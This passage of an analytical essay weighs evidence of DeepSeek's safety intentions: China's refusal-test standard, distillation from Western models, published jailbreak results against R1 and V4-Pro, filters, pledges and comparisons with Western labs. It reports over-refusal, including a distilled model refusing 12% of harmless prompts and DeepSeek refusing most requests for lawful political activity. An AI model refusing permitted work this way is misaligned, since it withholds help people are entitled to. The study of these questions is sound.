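| Refusal of questions the model should refuse | At least 500, covering 17 risks | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
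| Refusal of questions the model should answer | At least 500, on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, and gender and health | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Safety of the content it generates | At least 2,000, covering 31 risks | At least 1,000, by hand and again by automated means | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |

The standard is officially a recommendation. But regulators refer to it when they judge whether a company has complied with the binding measures, so the Future of Life Institute considers it effectively compulsory.

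#### What the tests reward

Eight of the 17 risks in the refusal test come under "socialist core values". They include subversion of the state, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism and obscenity. The other nine are kinds of discrimination. The list does not include biological weapons or cyberattacks by name, although it has a general entry for other illegal content.

A company that copied its refusals from a Western model would have trouble passing without adding more. If the question bank covers all 17 risks equally, a model that answers every question about one risk and refuses all the rest scores 94.1%, just below the limit. GPT and Claude models would probably answer some questions that the Chinese government thinks harmful to the national image.

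The standard's 5% limit on wrongful refusals also discourages crude copying. In the experiment by Lee, Park and colleagues, an R1-distilled model trained on 1,000 safety examples refused 12% of harmless prompts. It would fail if it refused the standard's harmless questions at the same rate.

DeepSeek's political refusals may go further than the standard requires. Under the standard, providers are to answer everything that is not obviously extreme or an obvious attempt to obtain illegal content. In the study by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek's model refused 90.3% of requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity set in China, such as petitions and articles, though the standard's harmless questions may be quite different. A company has a reason to refuse too much if it fears punishment for one bad answer more than complaints about unhelpful ones.

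The standard's 90% requirement applies to what the model itself produces before any further processing, so on a literal reading, a company can't meet it with an outside filter. In DeepSeek's own tests, about 82% of V3's answers and 75% of R1's were safe without the filter. Those tests used different questions from the standard's, and both models are older than the standard, but similar results today would give DeepSeek a legal reason to train the models themselves to be more cautious.

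#### Compliance and concern

DeepSeek knows these rules well, because a DeepSeek company in Beijing helped draft the 2025 standard. No DeepSeek company is listed as a drafter of its predecessor, TC260's February 2024 *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The list of drafters does not show what each one argued for. DeepSeek may have joined to improve safety, to limit the burden on itself or because the authorities invited it after its success with R1.

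The rules make it harder to infer a motive even from strong evidence. In the invented example, suppose half the developers who wanted refusals were worried about harm and the other half only about regulators. If 65% of the first half and 55% of the second build a safety reward model, there is still a 92% chance that a developer with such a model wanted refusals, made up of a 50% chance that it was worried about harm and a 42% chance that it was worried only about regulators. The reward model nearly rules out indifference but is only weak evidence of which motive the developer had.

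Safety work that the law does not require would reveal more about DeepSeek's intentions than copied refusals do. The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly covers "frontier" risks, such as a model helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control. A company that tested for these risks would be going beyond its legal duties, though it might still be trying to please officials, since government guidance encourages such tests.

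### Better evidence of what DeepSeek wants

Evidence of DeepSeek's intentions is strongest when it is hard to produce by accident and hard to fake. Deliberate departures from the teacher model's behaviour therefore rank first, followed by money and staff devoted to safety, tests before release, responses to reported failures and, last, public commitments.

#### Departures from the teacher

Imitation can't explain why a student model does something its teacher would not do. DeepSeek's models differ most clearly from Western models on politics, where they avoid subjects that Western models discuss. If DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe" answers, as Anthropic alleges, it wanted a result that ordinary copying would not have produced. The China-specific rules in its official filter support the same conclusion.

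This evidence is much less useful for weapons, fraud and hacking. DeepSeek's models refuse plain requests on these subjects about as reliably as Western ones, so there is no departure to explain. V4-Pro's willingness to write manipulative replies in Kanke's tests would count as a departure only if DeepSeek had trained V4 to refuse such requests and then removed that behaviour, and no public evidence indicates that it did.

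#### Money and staff

DeepSeek has published very little about what it spends on safety. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* scores the company's disclosures item by item, and DeepSeek got 4 of the first 15 points, which concern training data. It got no points for disclosing the sources of its human-written data, the instructions it gave the writers or how it paid them. DeepSeek tells users that it combines automated and manual review to reduce the effect of biased data on its models' values, but it does not say how many reviewers it has.

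The safety reward model shows that DeepSeek made a decision about safety, but not that it invested heavily in it. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) reports that R1 cost $294,000 to train, so the last 400 steps, which included the safety reward, must have cost less than that. Labelling the data could have cost more. If people had spent one minute on each of the 106,000 safety prompts, the work would have taken about 1,770 hours, or nearly a year for one full-time employee. If V3 did the labelling, it would have cost very little.

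The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Alibaba and Z.ai slightly higher grades than DeepSeek because those two companies have dedicated safety teams. They gave DeepSeek an F for its safety framework because it has not published one. The institute also writes that DeepSeek's rating reflects Chinese regulation more than leadership by the company itself. It uses the same sentence for Alibaba and Z.ai, so this is closer to a general view of Chinese companies than a finding about DeepSeek.

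#### Tests before release

A company that tests for a danger before release must at least have considered it. DeepSeek's internal safety test is good evidence of effort because someone at the company had to choose the topics and write the questions. However, DeepSeek ran part of its published evaluation after R1's release.

For V4, the institute looked for tests of five dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, deception by the model, and manipulation. It found no mention of any of them in DeepSeek's documents. DeepSeek also did not answer the institute's survey.

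DeepSeek may have done more safety testing than it has published. DIGITIMES, a technology news site, relays a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. The report relies on unnamed sources and gives neither the date nor the scope of the evaluation, and DeepSeek did not comment. Chinese law does not require such an evaluation, so it would be some of the best evidence that the company worries about more than compliance. But an anonymous account of an undated test is weak evidence. Experts quoted in the article say that Chinese companies keep such results private because the authorities are wary of AI risks and publicity could damage confidence in the market.

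The index relies mainly on public documents, and the institute concedes that this makes it hard to distinguish secrecy from poor practice. Chinese companies also submit safety assessments to regulators, so DeepSeek may have given officials test results that no outside researcher has seen.

#### Responses to reported failures

A developer's response to a known failure is better evidence of its intentions than the failure itself, because the developer can no longer claim ignorance. DeepSeek had early warnings. Singer (2025) notes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that a model older than R1 was easy to jailbreak and reportedly gave a user a recipe for methamphetamine. Cisco's jailbreak test of R1 followed in early 2025.

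DeepSeek's response was mixed. It published R1's poor jailbreak results in *Nature*, partly because of the referees' comments, and advised developers to add their own filters. R1-0528, the May 2025 update, was more secure than R1 in the US government's tests, but a common jailbreak still nearly always worked on it.

The most damaging case is from 2026, when Struppek and colleagues found that a publicly known jailbreak for V3.2 still worked on V4-Pro. Testing V4-Pro with well-known jailbreaks before its release would probably have revealed the problem. DeepSeek may not have run such a test, may have run it and released the model anyway, or may have relied on filters to stop the attack. None of these possibilities suggests that jailbreak resistance was a high priority in training V4-Pro, but only the second would mean that DeepSeek knowingly released a model with that weakness.

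#### Public commitments

DeepSeek and sixteen other companies signed the Chinese industry's safety pledge of December 2024. The pledge, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), calls for companies to set up safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and carry out safety research. Singer points out that it closely resembles the commitments that mostly Western companies made at a summit in Seoul earlier that year. The Seoul text centres on "redlines", levels of danger that a company promises not to cross, while the Chinese pledge has more on data security and a specific line on open-source models.

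That line matters because DeepSeek publishes its weights. It released R1 about a month after the pledge, with no filter attached to the weights. It later advised developers to build one, which could count as a safety measure for open-source models but leaves the work to them.

Signing the pledge required little of a company and may not have been entirely voluntary. The alliance behind it takes guidance from China's industry ministry, and Singer notes that the alliance's earlier initiatives became the basis for regulation. A company might sign because it agrees, because it expects the promises to become law, or because not signing would look bad.

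*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) describes DeepSeek as conspicuously absent from a second round of commitments in July 2025. A reader replied under the article that the second round was only a work plan, which companies had not yet signed, and that DeepSeek had disclosed that same month how it was carrying out the original pledge. The text of the second round, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), lists seven commitments, including red-team tests (simulated attacks) before every release or update. It presents members of a research network as the initiators and names no companies as signatories, which fits the reader's account of the second round. DeepSeek's absence is therefore not good evidence that it had changed its mind about the original pledge.

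### Missing refusals and accidental losses

A missing refusal also does not show that DeepSeek is indifferent to safety. Developers can lose safeguards unintentionally, as Yong and Bach's experiments with harmless reasoning training showed. R1 was less safe than V3 despite its safety reward, so a tester who saw only R1's answers might have wrongly concluded that DeepSeek had made no effort to make it safe.

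Indifference becomes a better explanation when a developer knows about a weakness, could easily fix it and doesn't. DeepSeek partly fits this description. It has known since at least 2025 that jailbreaks work on its models, and in one of Yong and Bach's experiments, adding 50 safety examples was enough to restore most refusals. But the model in that experiment was far smaller than V4-Pro and was tested with plain requests rather than jailbreaks, so we don't know how hard it would be to make V4-Pro resist jailbreaks.

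DeepSeek may also have chosen to rely on a filter for its own service rather than spend heavily on training its models to refuse. Anyone who downloads a model can train it to stop refusing, so a developer that publishes its weights might see little point in that spending. DeepSeek's filter stopped most jailbreaks of R1 in the company's tests. Relying on it would be a deliberate safety policy, though it would cover only DeepSeek's own service.

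The paid interface is harder to explain this way, because DeepSeek controls it and could filter it. The jailbreaks by Struppek and colleagues nearly always succeeded there. Under the Chinese standard, companies that offer programming interfaces also count as service providers and should monitor user input for attacks. If DeepSeek filters its app but leaves the interface open, it probably cares more about the app's users or legal risks. However, outsiders have inferred the lack of a filter from test results, and DeepSeek has not confirmed it.

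Chinese regulation could also explain this combination of strengths and weaknesses. The standard's instructions for the refusal test do not require jailbreaks, so a company that trained its model mainly to pass would end up with one that refuses plain requests but complies with disguised ones, much as V4-Pro does. Training on copied refusals could produce the same result.

### Western developers by the same standard

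Western companies also train on other models' outputs, and the same caution applies to them. Microsoft deliberately trained Phi-4 on text from GPT models. If Phi-4 refuses a request in GPT's words, that is weak evidence of what Microsoft considers dangerous, and Microsoft's own safety tests would be a better guide.

*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers have also launched products based on Chinese open models. If one of these products avoided a question about Tiananmen Square, it would be unfair to conclude that its developer supports Chinese censorship. If the developer learned of the problem and did nothing for a year, that would be some evidence of what it was willing to accept. The same standard should apply to DeepSeek when its models repeat a refusal that Anthropic or OpenAI designed.

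Western companies' safety promises are not fully reliable either. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models came close to specified danger levels, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Those pledges were public and more specific than the one DeepSeek signed. The Future of Life Institute, citing Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, calls stated commitments an unreliable guide to what companies do.

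Western companies may also be motivated by compliance. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, so safety reports from OpenAI and Anthropic are no longer purely voluntary. Sarah Sun, who runs a non-profit on AI governance in Singapore, told DIGITIMES that American companies also publish risk assessments partly to support their fundraising.

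After these discounts, there is still far more public evidence of deliberate safety work at Anthropic and OpenAI than at DeepSeek. Both describe tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks in detail, including the number of questions, the tools the model could use and the comparison with human experts. Such tests are expensive, and a company can't copy their results from another model's answers. The institute gave Anthropic 2.66 points out of a possible 4.3, OpenAI 2.28 and DeepSeek 0.47. It also gave failing grades to xAI, at 0.65, and the French company Mistral, at 0.33, so a poor record of published safety work is not limited to Chinese developers or to companies accused of distillation.
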